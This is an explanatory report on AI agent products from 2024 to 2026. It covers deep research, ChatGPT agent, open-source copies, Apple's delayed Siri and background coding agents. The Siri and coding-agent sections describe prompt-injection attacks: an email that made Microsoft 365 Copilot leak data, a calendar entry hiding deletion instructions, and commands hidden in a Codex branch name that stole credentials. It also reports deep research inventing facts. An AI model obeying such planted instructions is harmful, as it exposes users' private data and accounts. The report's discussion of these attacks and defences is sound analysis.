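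Deep research's headline result was 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. OpenAI's earlier o1 model had scored 9.1%. The comparison was uneven, as it was in Devin's launch chart, because deep research could browse the web and run code and the other models in the table could not. Deep research also scored 67.4% on GAIA, where the previous record was 63.6%.

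OpenAI also tested the agent on expert tasks that would take a person between one and nine hours. It advertised reports "at the level of a research analyst", but its charts show pass rates below about 25% on these tasks. The rates depended less on how long a task would take a person than on its estimated economic value. OpenAI concluded that different things are difficult for models and for people. This is a good reason to be careful with claims that an agent can do "hours" of human work, because the time a task takes a person may not be what makes it hard for the agent.

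Reports with citations are easier to check but can still be wrong. OpenAI warned that its deep research agent could invent facts, had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumours, and often failed to convey how uncertain its claims were. OpenAI released the agent to Pro subscribers before publishing its system card.

Reviewers liked deep research much better than Operator. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* found it impressively competent, while Operator had struggled with basic tasks. OpenAI released both within two weeks, so the difference probably has a lot to do with the kind of work each did. At launch, deep research could only read the open web and files the user uploaded. It couldn't buy the wrong item or email the wrong person, so OpenAI could let it run for 5 to 30 minutes without asking permission. A mistake left the user with a flawed report,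 which could be corrected before anyone acted on it.

### Four products and a price war

Perplexity released its Deep Research tool 12 days after OpenAI released its own, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, demonstrated DeepSearch three days later, according to The Washington Times (2025). Willison (2025), in *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*, observed that Google, OpenAI and Perplexity had given the same name to tools that did effectively the same thing.

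Prices for research agents ranged from free to $200 a month. ETCentric's *Perplexity Deep Research Productivity Tool Offers a Free Tier* compared Google's $20 monthly subscription with OpenAI's $200 one. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has its own 'Deep Research' tool now too*, Perplexity gave everyone five free queries a day, or about 150 a month, and paying users 500 a day. A free Perplexity user could therefore run more queries than an OpenAI customer who paid $200. The services weren't necessarily equivalent, since Perplexity's agent worked for only two to four minutes, and OpenAI attributed its limits to the cost of computing. BGR reported that xAI raised the price of the X subscription that included its new Grok model from $22 to $40 a month when the model launched.

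Competition very likely affected the products' names and Perplexity's decision to give so much away. It's less clear that competition changed OpenAI's plans. When OpenAI launched deep research, 12 days before Perplexity's announcement, it said it expected to extend access to its cheaper Plus plan in about a month. OpenAI had also probably started work on its agent before Google's launch, since it couldn't easily have trained one from scratch in the 53 days between the two launches. Google's product may still have influenced the timing and name of OpenAI's.

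### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator and deep research into ChatGPT agent. It had noticed that people often gave Operator tasks better suited to deep research, but deep research couldn't log in to a website or click through it to refine a search. ChatGPT agent had a visual browser, a faster text-only browser, a command line and access to apps such as Gmail. It could also repeat a task on a schedule, such as preparing a report every Monday.

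The agent had gained a lot of access but little freedom from approval, and it still had to ask before making purchases. Many more people could use it, because OpenAI included the Plus and Team plans from the start, although not yet in Switzerland or the European Economic Area. OpenAI acknowledged that these changes made the overall risk higher than Operator's, even with stronger safeguards. It expected to keep adjusting "the amount of oversight required from the user" to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe, and it did not mention rivals as a reason.

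Few subscribers kept using ChatGPT agent. The Information reported that it peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch, about 11% of paying users, and fell below one million within a few months. OpenAI had set an internal goal for 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. If that goal counted all 680 million weekly users, the target was 68 million people, nearly twice the number who paid for ChatGPT. OpenAI also halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

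A person with knowledge of the project told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. This makes it hard to explain the 2025 launches as a response to customer demand. Companies may have been trying to claim a market before their rivals did, or they may just have misjudged it. Altman had predicted at the start of the year that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". An executive who believed that would have wanted to release an agent even without competitors.

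## How fast open projects copied agent products, 2024 to 2026

When a company launched an agent early to claim a market, others soon copied the idea. Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and change, sometimes released a free version within days.

| Commercial agent | Open version | Days between | Test | Commercial score | Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, 12 March 2024 | OpenDevin (now OpenHands), 13 March 2024 | 1 | – | – | – |
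| Devin, 12 March 2024 | SWE-agent, 2 April 2024 | 21 | SWE-bench | 13.86% (of 570) | 12.29% |
| OpenAI's Operator, 23 January 2025 | Open Computer Agent, 6 May 2025 | 103 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI's deep research, 2 February 2025 | Open Deep Research, 4 February 2025 | 2 | GAIA | 67.36% | 55.15% |
| Manus, March 2025 | OpenManus, 6 March 2025 | 5 at most | GAIA | 86.5% | – |

Only two of these pairs have scores on the same test, and the day counts are less precise than they look. GitHub's record for OpenDevin (2024) shows that its founders created a repository the day after Devin's launch, when they were only starting work on the agent.

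SWE-agent probably wasn't a copy. It came from a Princeton group that included creators of SWE-bench, and noze's *SWE-agent* dates its release to 2 April 2024. Three weeks is very little time to design an agent, tune it and run it on 2,294 problems, so the researchers had most likely started before they heard of Devin. In other cases the open project came first. *Agents Go Deep* points out that gpt-researcher was running agentic web searches in 2023, well before Google or OpenAI sold them. In 2026, companies imitated OpenClaw, another open project.

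The open coding agents caught up with Devin quickly. The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition AI* compared SWE-agent's 12.29% on SWE-bench with Devin's 13.86%, a difference well within the sampling error on Devin's score. Devin still had a waiting list, so most programmers could try only SWE-agent, which was free. By mid-2024 OpenDevin reported 25% on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes. Lite is easier than the full benchmark (SWE-agent scored 18% on it), so OpenDevin's result was probably only slightly better than Devin's.

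In November 2024, *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (Neubig and Wang, 2024) reported that OpenHands, formerly OpenDevin, scored 41.7% on SWE-bench Lite using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Devin went on general sale a month later.

OpenManus, a free project, was the most hastily built of the copies. Thompson, in *OpenManus Achieves 33,000 GitHub Stars in Under 10 Days*, dates its launch to 6 March 2025, five days before Rai, Zhu and Chan (2025) covered Manus for Bloomberg in *China’s Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead*. Its developers said that four of them had built it within three hours, which is long enough to connect a model to some tools but not to test the result on hundreds of tasks. More than 16,000 GitHub users starred the project in its first two days, though stars measure interest and not whether the agent worked.

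### What Hugging Face built in a day

The best-documented case is Open Deep Research, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. Its researchers tried OpenAI's deep research, were impressed, and gave themselves 24 hours to reproduce its results and publish the code. They tested their version on GAIA, a benchmark on which OpenAI had just claimed the top score.

GAIA has more than 450 questions at three levels of difficulty. A very good model should manage the first level, while the third needs long chains of steps. Every question has one short correct answer, so software can mark it by matching text. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) gives an example in which the agent must say which fruits in a 2008 painting were also on the October 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner that later served as a floating prop in the film *The Last Voyage*. It must list them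 clockwise from the 12 o'clock position in the painting. To do this, the agent has to recognise the fruits, identify the ship, find the menu and compare it with the painting, and a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong.

The team took a simple text-only browser and a file reader from Microsoft Research's Magentic-One agent and barely changed them. Hugging Face said in its announcement that the team used OpenAI's o1 as the model. The open copy of an OpenAI product therefore ran on a paid OpenAI model, though users could connect a different one.

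The main improvement was in how the model requested actions. Most harnesses have the model write each tool call in a structured text format called JSON, but Hugging Face had it write short programs instead. If an agent needs to follow four lines of search with five actions in each, JSON takes 20 calls, while one program can run them all. Programs can also store an image or a partial result for use several steps later. The same set-up scored 55.15% on GAIA's public questions with programs and 33% with JSON. The best earlier open harness had reached about 46%.

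OpenAI's agent had scored about 12 points higher than Hugging Face's. Hugging Face attributed part of the gap to its own browser, which couldn't see or click through pages as Operator could. TechCrunch, quoted in the online discussion *Open Deep Research* (2025), thought the crucial missing component was o3, the model behind OpenAI's agent.

Later tests suggest that access to o3 alone wouldn't have been enough. Researchers at Princeton ran Hugging Face's harness with 15 models and published the scores in *HF Open Deep Research*. Some are surprising:

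| Model in Hugging Face's harness | GAIA score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 35.8% |
| o3 | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24.9% |

The public version of o3 did much worse than GPT-4.1, a model without o3's training in step-by-step reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. These are single runs, but differences of 20 points or more are too large to be chance. Some models evidently suited Hugging Face's harness badly, so the scores don't just reflect how good the models were. *GAIA Benchmark*, from the same Princeton project, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% in a different harness, nearly double its score in Hugging Face's.

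OpenAI had trained its own version of o3 to browse, presumably with tools much like those in the product. Hugging Face's one-day copy probably fell short because it lacked that fit between model and tools. The comparison is also weak because GAIA's answers had leaked widely online. OpenAI blocked several websites during its own test for this reason, and an agent that could still reach them might have an unfair advantage.

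The copy was also hard to use, despite its score. People who tried the public demo complained in the comments that they waited in long queues and then got an error. In one case, the harness had sent the model about 420,000 tokens, when the limit was 128,000. A commenter in *Open Deep Research* said that open versions of newly announced products usually disappoint or fail to gain users.

### Why the harness was easy to copy

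*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a harness can improve performance when the model stays the same, by testing GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite under different conditions.

| What GPT-4 Turbo had to work with | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Files picked by search software | 2.67% |
| An ordinary command line | 11.00% |
| SWE-agent's own commands | 18.00% |

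Most of the gain came from letting the model act at all, and the rest came from commands designed for a model instead of a person. SWE-agent shows at most 100 lines of a file at once, because irrelevant text costs money and distracts the model. It checks the syntax of each edit, rejects invalid ones and shows the model the error. If a search finds more than 50 matches, it withholds them and suggests a narrower search.

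The score fell to 10.3% without the editing command and to 12.7% when the model was shown whole files. It was lower with a search tool that stepped through matches one at a time, like the ones programmers use, than with no search tool (12.0% against 15.7%), because the model tended to look at every match until it ran out of budget.

None of this required training a model, and anyone can now read the code. Developers can also learn a lot about a closed harness by watching the product, because the agent displays its plan, the pages it opens and the commands it runs. Companies have published useful parts themselves. Liang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) could build *OpenManus* quickly because so much of it already existed, and they thank the makers of Anthropic's computer-use code and of Browser Use, an open-source tool for controlling a browser.

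As models improved, agents could perform well with simpler harnesses. In 2025 SWE-agent's developers wrote a replacement, mini-swe-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of code. With Claude Sonnet 4 it resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked for fairness. Anthropic had reported about 70% with its own unpublished harness. The developers of mini-swe-agent later reported 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. SWE-bench's maintainers now use mini-swe-agent to compare models. A startup whose main asset is a clever harness has much less to protect than Cognition had in early 2024.

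### Open models trained to be agents

Open projects found it harder to replace the commercial models they had been using. Yang and colleagues also tried open models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, but these performed poorly as agents. Llama 3's context window held only about 8,000 tokens, too few for a long session. A year later, the gap between open and commercial models was still wide. In the Princeton harness that suited Claude 3.7 Sonnet so well, DeepSeek V3 scored 36.4% on GAIA and failed every question at the hardest level.

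Agents that operate a computer depend on the model in the same way. Hugging Face announced in February 2025 that it would build one, but did not release Open Computer Agent until May. Such an agent needs a model that can find a button in a picture and give its coordinates. TechRadar's *There’s a new AI agent ready to browse the web* quotes the launch announcement, which credited this ability to Qwen-VL, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Decoder still judged the agent more of a demonstration than a practical tool.

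Developers therefore began training open-weight models specifically for agent work:

- Mistral, a French AI company, worked with the makers of OpenHands on Devstral, a coding model. Wang and Neubig, in *Devstral*, reported that it beat every other open model on SWE-bench Verified by a large margin.
- Alibaba trained Tongyi DeepResearch for long web searches. According to McConnon, in *Deep research on a dime*, it rose to the top of Hugging Face's list of most downloaded models.
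- For computer use, *CUA-SWE* (2026) cites UI-TARS, a ByteDance model that learned to act from screenshots, and OpenCUA, whose developers published recorded demonstrations and tools for processing them along with trained models.

In late 2025, closed models still dominated tasks that required a lot of searching, according to Hugging Face's *Gaia2 Leaderboard Update*, which compared them with two open models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, on Gaia2, the successor to GAIA.

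By May 2026 this was no longer true of the original GAIA. Wizwand's *Agentic Search on GAIA text*, which collects published results on GAIA's text-only questions, listed MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a fairly small open-weight model, at 80.3%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 75.1%, between GPT-5 at 76.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 71.5%. The scores come from different developers and harnesses, so small differences mean little. GPT-5 was also nine months old by then, and GAIA had become too easy to distinguish the best agents from one another. GAIA's maintainers closed their leaderboard for the public questions because it was "no longer informative". In June 2026 an entry combining several open and closed models scored 93.36% on the private questions.

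WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites, measures the delay better. Operator's model scored 58.1% in January 2025. In mid-2026 the top agent on the list kept by Steel, a company that tracks agent benchmarks, ran on the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and scored 74.3%, close to the human score of 78.2%. Closed models led Steel's lists for research and difficult searches. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones overall. Developers could therefore copy a harness in days, but they took months, and sometimes more than a year, to match the model's trained ability.

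### Whether copying hurried releases

A company that expects a free copy of its product within days might release sooner to get what lead it can. Futurism took Hugging Face's copy as a sign of how replaceable OpenAI's tools had become, and an executive who agreed might well have felt pressure to release quickly.

But fast copying can also be a reason to delay a release. Rivals can't copy a product they haven't seen, so a company that expects imitation may keep an agent private until it has something harder to reproduce, such as a better model.

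Cognition's release of Devin doesn't fit the claim that open copies pushed companies to ship sooner. OpenDevin and SWE-agent were free to use by spring 2024, and OpenDevin had probably passed Devin's published score by the middle of the year, but Cognition kept Devin off general sale until December. It may have needed the time to make Devin reliable, in which case reliability affected the release date more than the copies did.

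OpenAI's deep research is a closer test, because Hugging Face copied it while OpenAI was still deciding who could use the original. Before Hugging Face started, OpenAI already planned to give Plus subscribers access in about a month. It did so on 25 February, 23 days after launch, so competition could have sped up access by a week at most. Perplexity's free product, which people could use without installing anything, seems a likelier source of pressure than Hugging Face's demo, which had a queue. OpenAI did not cite competition when it announced the change.

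Commercial launches set the timetable for open projects, and there is little sign of the reverse. Hugging Face's researchers wrote that they began their project because of OpenAI's launch, and the founders of OpenDevin and OpenManus named their projects after the products they were following.

### Whether copying weakened restraint

The case that copying undermines a company's caution is stronger, though it depends on where the company applies that caution. Access limits are the easiest to get around. OpenManus's developers advertised that their agent, unlike Manus, needed no invitation code, and Hugging Face wanted anyone to be able to run a research agent at home. Permission prompts in an open harness are also weak protection against a determined user, who can delete the code that displays them.

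Safeguards are harder to remove from a rented model than from a downloaded one. As long as Hugging Face's agent used o1, OpenAI could train o1 to refuse certain requests and could close the account of someone who misused it. Once a user has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't cut off access, and the user can retrain the model to refuse less. A company's restrictions therefore limited copies of its agents more effectively in early 2025, when the good copies still needed its models, than in 2026, when DeepSeek V3.2 could run a leading browser agent.

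Even so, the delay is useful. More than three months after OpenAI's restricted release of Operator, Hugging Face's alternative still wasn't fit for everyday use. A company that holds back an ability it has trained can probably gain some months for testing or for others to prepare, but it can't expect to keep the ability from the public indefinitely.

It is harder to tell whether this makes executives less willing to hold back. They could easily justify dropping a burdensome safeguard by arguing that someone else will release the product anyway. But a company also has to consider how much blame it would take, as OpenAI apparently did before releasing Operator, and a free copy on GitHub would not have reduced the blame on OpenAI.

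### What outsiders can check

Open projects also made agents easier to study. Princeton's researchers could test 15 models in Hugging Face's harness because they had the code, but they couldn't do the same with OpenAI's deep research because OpenAI had disclosed little about its harness. Cognition published the code changes that Devin made on SWE-bench, which let others check the score. It didn't publish Devin itself, so outsiders couldn't vary the conditions as Yang and colleagues did with SWE-agent.

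This matters because companies publish little about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public in 135 of the 240 cases. Only four agents had public safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from its underlying model. Open code doesn't automatically provide the missing information, because someone still has to do the testing, and a project assembled in three hours is unlikely to have been tested much.

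Several large developers have since published their own harnesses. OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex as open source, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, have done the same with their coding agents. Anthropic has kept Claude Code proprietary, though programmers can use OpenCode, an open-source competitor. A model developer loses little revenue by giving away a harness if users then pay for the model. Outsiders can read the code to see when the software prompts the user for approval and what the sandbox blocks, but they can't see how the developer trained the model to behave when nothing blocks it.

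## Apple's delayed Siri, 2024 to 2026

Apple promised an agent before Anthropic, Google or OpenAI had released one that could use a computer, but shipped it more than a year after all three had released theirs. The delay is a useful test of whether a large company can wait without serious harm, although Apple did not plan to wait so long.

In June 2024, Apple (2024) announced a new version of Siri, the voice assistant on its phones and computers. Siri would draw on the user's messages, emails and other personal data, respond to what was on the screen, and take hundreds of actions in apps from Apple and other companies. A user could say "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended" without remembering whether Jamie had sent it by text or email. If the user asked when a relative's flight would land, Siri would find the flight details and check them against live tracking.

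These are short jobs that the user starts, so Siri would work on its own for much less time than Devin. But it would have very broad access to data that many people would not show a colleague.

### Actions that apps declare

Operator and similar agents work from the screen. Apple instead had developers declare in advance what their apps could do. A 2024 session for developers, in which Apple followed a request through the system, describes the method:

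1. The developer picks a schema, which is a standard description of an action such as sending an email. The schema fixes what information goes in and what comes out. Apple had written schemas for more than 100 kinds of action.
2. The developer writes the code that performs the action in that particular app.
3. When the user asks for something, Apple's models choose the schema that fits. Apple trained them specifically to do this.
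4. The system looks in a "toolbox", which holds the declared actions of all the apps on the device, and the app's own code does the work.

When an app declares its actions, the model can email a photo by choosing the action and supplying the photo and the recipient. A computer-use agent would have to find the mail program, the new-message button and the attachment button, one click at a time. Declared actions should be faster and cheaper, and the model can't click the wrong thing.

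The drawback is that Siri can't call an action that no developer has declared, whereas a computer-use agent can try to operate anything that has a screen. Even in 2026, developers weren't sure which declared actions Siri could use. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one asked whether the new Siri could use actions that fit none of Apple's schemas, and complained that the documentation was ambiguous.

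Declaring actions also doesn't help with the harder part of the podcast request, which is working out what Jamie recommended and where.

### The postponement

Apple began advertising the new Siri in September 2024. According to Pixel Envy's *Apple Confirms Delayed Launch of Personalized Siri Features*, the company featured it in celebrity advertisements for its flagship iPhones. Tsai (2025), a Mac developer, collected reactions to the delay, including one commentator's view that Siri and the other AI features were the main reason Apple gave people to buy that year's phones.

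On 7 March 2025, Apple told a few journalists that the features would take "longer than we thought" and that it expected to release them "in the coming year". TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* reprints the statement, which gives no reason for the delay.

A reason for the delay leaked a week later, when Bloomberg obtained details of an internal meeting. Walker, Apple's Siri chief, had told staff that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Willison (2025), in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quotes Walker as adding that the features weren't ready for the public, "even though our competitors might have launched them in this state or worse."

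Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave a fuller account of the delay in June 2025 in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025). Apple had planned two designs. The first was running before the June 2024 announcement, and Federighi's team was highly confident of releasing it by December, or by spring at the latest. The team then spent months extending it to more app actions and improving its search, but couldn't get it to an acceptable quality. In spring 2025 Apple dropped it and moved to the second design.

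Apple also put Mike Rockwell, who had led work on the Vision Pro headset, in charge of Siri in 2025. *WWDC 2026*, an account by the enthusiast site Cupertino Lens, reports that chief executive Tim Cook had begun to doubt whether John Giannandrea, whose department did Apple's AI research, could deliver the new Siri. Rockwell reported to Federighi, which put Siri under the same executive as the rest of Apple's software.

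iPhone 16 buyers sued over the missing features. The Keyword (2026) reports that Apple settled their class action for $250 million in December 2025.

### What had shipped by December 2026

In June 2026, Apple (2026) announced the rebuilt assistant as Siri AI. In a demonstration, a presenter asked it to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri suggested dishes from the two countries playing, found a mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's messages, wrote an invitation with the menu, and got it ready to send to a group chat.

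Siri AI partly depends on Google. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* repeats a Bloomberg report that Apple derived its largest model from a special version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, and pays Google about $1 billion a year for it. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) describes a looser connection, in which Apple used Gemini to help train its own models. Federighi told reporters that Apple used none of the models Google offers its customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). All three accounts could be true if Apple adapted a version of Gemini for its own use.

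Apple released the delayed Siri to the public on 14 September 2026, 27 months after first announcing it. Apple's notices, 9to5Mac and *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) describe several limits of the release.

| Limit | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Status | Beta |
| Phones | iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, and all iPhone 16 or later models |
| Languages | English at first; French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish from late October; four more due by the end of the year |
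| European Union | Not on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches |
| China | Excluded when Apple announced it, pending regulatory approval |
| Heavy use | Caps on some features that need Apple's servers, with more use for most paying iCloud+ subscribers |

Early reviews were mixed. Engadget's testers found that Siri AI could answer complex questions. PhoneArena rated it below Gemini and complained of a bug that cut the assistant off mid-request.

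### Why it took so long

The best-supported explanation for the delay is that Apple's engineers couldn't make the first design work well enough. Walker, Federighi and Rockwell all gave some version of it. Executives naturally prefer to talk about high standards, so Walker's figures, which were embarrassing and came from a private meeting, are more credible than a prepared interview. By those figures, a person who made five requests a day would have seen at least one fail on a typical day.

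The executives' account became more flattering over time. TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Rockwell was saying Apple had scrapped a working version from 2025 because it didn't deliver "the vision". TechRadar was only partly convinced, since a company with Apple's talent might have known from the start what a proper AI assistant would need.

Devin and Operator failed more often in tests than Apple's first design, but their tasks were much harder than finding a podcast. Someone who pays $200 a month for a research preview also expects problems, whereas Apple planned to release Siri to ordinary phone owners after telling them in advertisements that it worked.

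Simon Willison, the programmer who had written about Operator's interface, suspected another cause, security. He called this "a hunch" in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, published the day after the postponement. Siri would have access to private data, read messages from strangers and be able to act, a combination that makes prompt injection especially dangerous. In Daring Fireball's *Simon Willison on the Privacy/Security Risks of Personalized Siri, vis-à-vis Prompt Injection* (2025), John Gruber went further, arguing that Apple had to get this right but might never be able to.

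In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could plant instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Copilot would follow them when the recipient later asked about something unrelated, and an image that loaded automatically would send out the stolen data. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

Limiting Siri to actions that apps declare gives only partial protection. An attacker can't make Siri do something that no app allows, but apps do allow it to send messages, which is enough to steal data. In a 2026 session for developers, Apple gave the example of a calendar entry with hidden instructions to delete the user's data. Apple's security engineers say they limit what the model may do and have it treat outside text as data instead of instructions, according to the summary of Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026).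 These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

The main problem with Willison's hunch as an explanation for the delay is that Apple released Siri AI even though nobody had solved prompt injection by September 2026. Apple may have decided that its defences had become good enough, as OpenAI did with Operator, but neither the leaked remarks nor the later interviews give security as a reason for the delay.

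In Europe, Apple cited security and blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large digital platforms. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the company claims that regulators would have forced it to give every rival assistant the same deep access to iPhones without adequate protection. It had proposed an intermediary program to control that access, phased in over 18 months, and says the European Commission refused. The argument has some merit, since Apple can't vouch for another company's defences. But Apple also has commercial reasons to resist opening iPhones to competitors, and the argument doesn't explain why Siri was late everywhere else.

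Apple's caution about privacy may have contributed indirectly to the delay by making the engineering harder. The company wanted to run much of its AI on the phone so that personal data would stay there. Willison supposed that small models on a phone would be much harder to make reliable than large ones on a server.

A third view is that Apple could take its time because it makes money from devices. The research firm IDC observed in *WWDC 2026* (2026) that Apple has rarely tried to be first to a trend. Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, said in the Tom's Guide interview that people buy products and experiences and that there was "no app" for Apple's AI. At the June 2026 launch, Federighi criticised unnamed companies that "appear to be racing forward" without clear regard for people, according to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'* (2026).

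This explains well why Apple could postpone Siri once it had failed, which a startup dependent on its next funding round might not have dared to do. It doesn't explain the failure, and it fits Apple's behaviour in 2024 badly, because a company content to wait would not have built an advertising campaign around software it couldn't yet ship. Federighi said that Apple showed the features in June 2024 partly because "the world wanted a really complete picture" of its thinking on AI. He named no rival, but this is fairly direct evidence that outside expectations affected the timing of the announcement.

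Apple's approach also became more like its competitors' during the delay. A year after Joswiak's remark, Siri AI came with its own app, which Fortune (2026) described as a more direct challenge to ChatGPT and Claude.

### What the delay cost

The clearest cost of the delay was the $250 million settlement, equal to about three months of Apple's reported payments to Google. The settlement was also partly the result of advertising the features too early, because iPhone 16 buyers would have had no promise to sue over if Apple had said nothing until September 2026.

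Apple's share price is weak evidence of how much the delay hurt the company. It fell by close to 2% after Apple unveiled Siri AI, according to Michigan Public (2026). The price could have fallen even if investors believed the lack of a modern Siri was seriously hurting Apple, because they may have already priced in its arrival or hoped for something better. Sales are not much easier to interpret, because people also choose phones for the camera, the battery and the price.

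Apple's customers had less reason to leave than the length of the delay suggests. Apple had connected Siri to ChatGPT by early 2025, so someone who wanted a better chatbot could keep their iPhone. But they couldn't get an assistant with the access to messages and apps that, according to PhoneArena, Gemini had offered on some Android phones for a while. None of these accounts reports that iPhone owners switched in large numbers.

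Apple also kept its main advantage, an assistant that comes with the phone, while OpenAI still has to persuade people to download an app. PhoneArena put Siri AI's reach at well over a billion iPhones, but this is probably too high because many older phones can't run it and it was missing from iPhones in the EU.

Apple's experience is therefore evidence against the claim that no company can wait without serious harm to its business. It is weaker evidence about companies whose main product is the model or the agent, because a programmer can replace a coding agent in an afternoon, while someone changing phones has to move photos, messages and purchases.

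The delay is also weak evidence about deliberate restraint, because Apple had meant to ship by spring 2025 at the latest. Apple did hold back a product it considered unreliable, knowing that its competitors had lower standards, and suffered some embarrassment as a result. But it had already gained publicity by announcing the product early, as Cognition did with Devin.

Apple could catch up partly because Google had kept developing its models. By 2026, Apple could pay for a model that Google had spent years developing. A single company can buy a model instead of doing most of the development itself, but only if another company is still developing them.

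## Coding agents that work in the background, 2025 to 2026

Programmers can easily switch between coding agents, so the companies that sell these agents had more reason than Apple to keep up with their competitors. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub, Google and Cursor all released agents that could take on a whole programming task, and most of these could work in the background. By 2026 a programmer could run many of them at once.

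| Date | Release or deal | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Code | An agent that works from the command line on the programmer's own computer |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI's Codex CLI | A similar command-line agent, with open code |
| 16 May 2025 | Cloud version of Codex | Agents that work on OpenAI's servers and return changes for review |
| 19 May 2025 | GitHub Copilot's coding agent | An agent that programmers can assign to an issue on GitHub |
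| July 2025 | Cognition's purchase of Windsurf | A code editor to sell alongside Devin |
| 2 February 2026 | Codex desktop app | One place to manage several agents |
| May 2026 | xAI's Grok Build model | A model specialised for coding agents |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Work | Agents for office work, next to Codex in the ChatGPT app |

Google's Jules and Cursor's background agents, both from 2025, work much like the cloud version of Codex. So does Devin, which was already on sale when the others appeared.

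### From a bug report to a pull request

A real bug makes the process easier to follow. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reproduce a report about stdlib, a JavaScript library with a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function returned three sentences, two of which were just an exclamation mark. A background agent might handle it like this:

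1. The programmer hands over the bug. With Copilot, this means assigning the GitHub issue to the agent. Devin takes requests through a website or Slack, a workplace chat service, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).
2. The service starts a sandbox on a remote computer and copies the repository into it. The programmer's own files don't change.
3. The agent finds the function, reads it and plans a repair.
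4. The agent edits the code, adds a test for "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" and runs the project's other tests. If any fail, it tries again. Most tasks took the cloud version of Codex between 1 and 30 minutes when it launched.
5. The changes go into a pull request. Codex also returns its test results and a log of the commands it ran.
6. A person reads the changes and then merges them into the project, asks for corrections or closes the request.

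### Approving the result instead of each action

An agent on the programmer's own computer can delete a file that exists nowhere else, so there is good reason to approve its commands one at a time. In the cloud, the agent can only damage a copy, and the project doesn't change until someone merges the pull request. Background agents are also meant to free the programmer to do something else, which approving every command would prevent. The programmer becomes what Feng and colleagues call an approver, even if the same model previously needed permission for every edit.

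Reviewing a finished change with test results is often a better use of a programmer's attention than reviewing 40 separate commands. The finished change is easier to judge, and programmers already review each other's work this way.

A pull request shows only what the agent did to the code. If the agent leaks a password while it works, closing the pull request doesn't undo the leak. For security reasons, OpenAI at first gave the cloud version of Codex no general internet access, but it later made access optional. In March 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw, by then patched, that let an attacker hide commands in the name of a branch (a parallel version of a repository). Codex would run the commands while setting up a task, before it had written any code to review, and the attacker could steal the credentials it used for GitHub.

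### Review when many agents run at once

Suppose an agent needs 30 minutes for a task and a programmer needs 15 minutes to review the resulting pull request. One agent produces two pull requests an hour, which leaves the programmer half an hour for other work. Ten agents produce 20 an hour, which would take five hours to review. The programmer then has to let pull requests pile up, review them less carefully, or get something else to review them.

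By early 2026, many developers had started running agents on several tasks at once, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) describes the same trend among Codex users.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the best public record of what happens to agents' work, a dataset of the same name with 932,791 pull requests from five agents. The researchers identified the pull requests from the agents' accounts, labels and other traces on GitHub. A smaller set of 33,596 comes from projects with more than 100 stars and includes reviews and comments. These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025.

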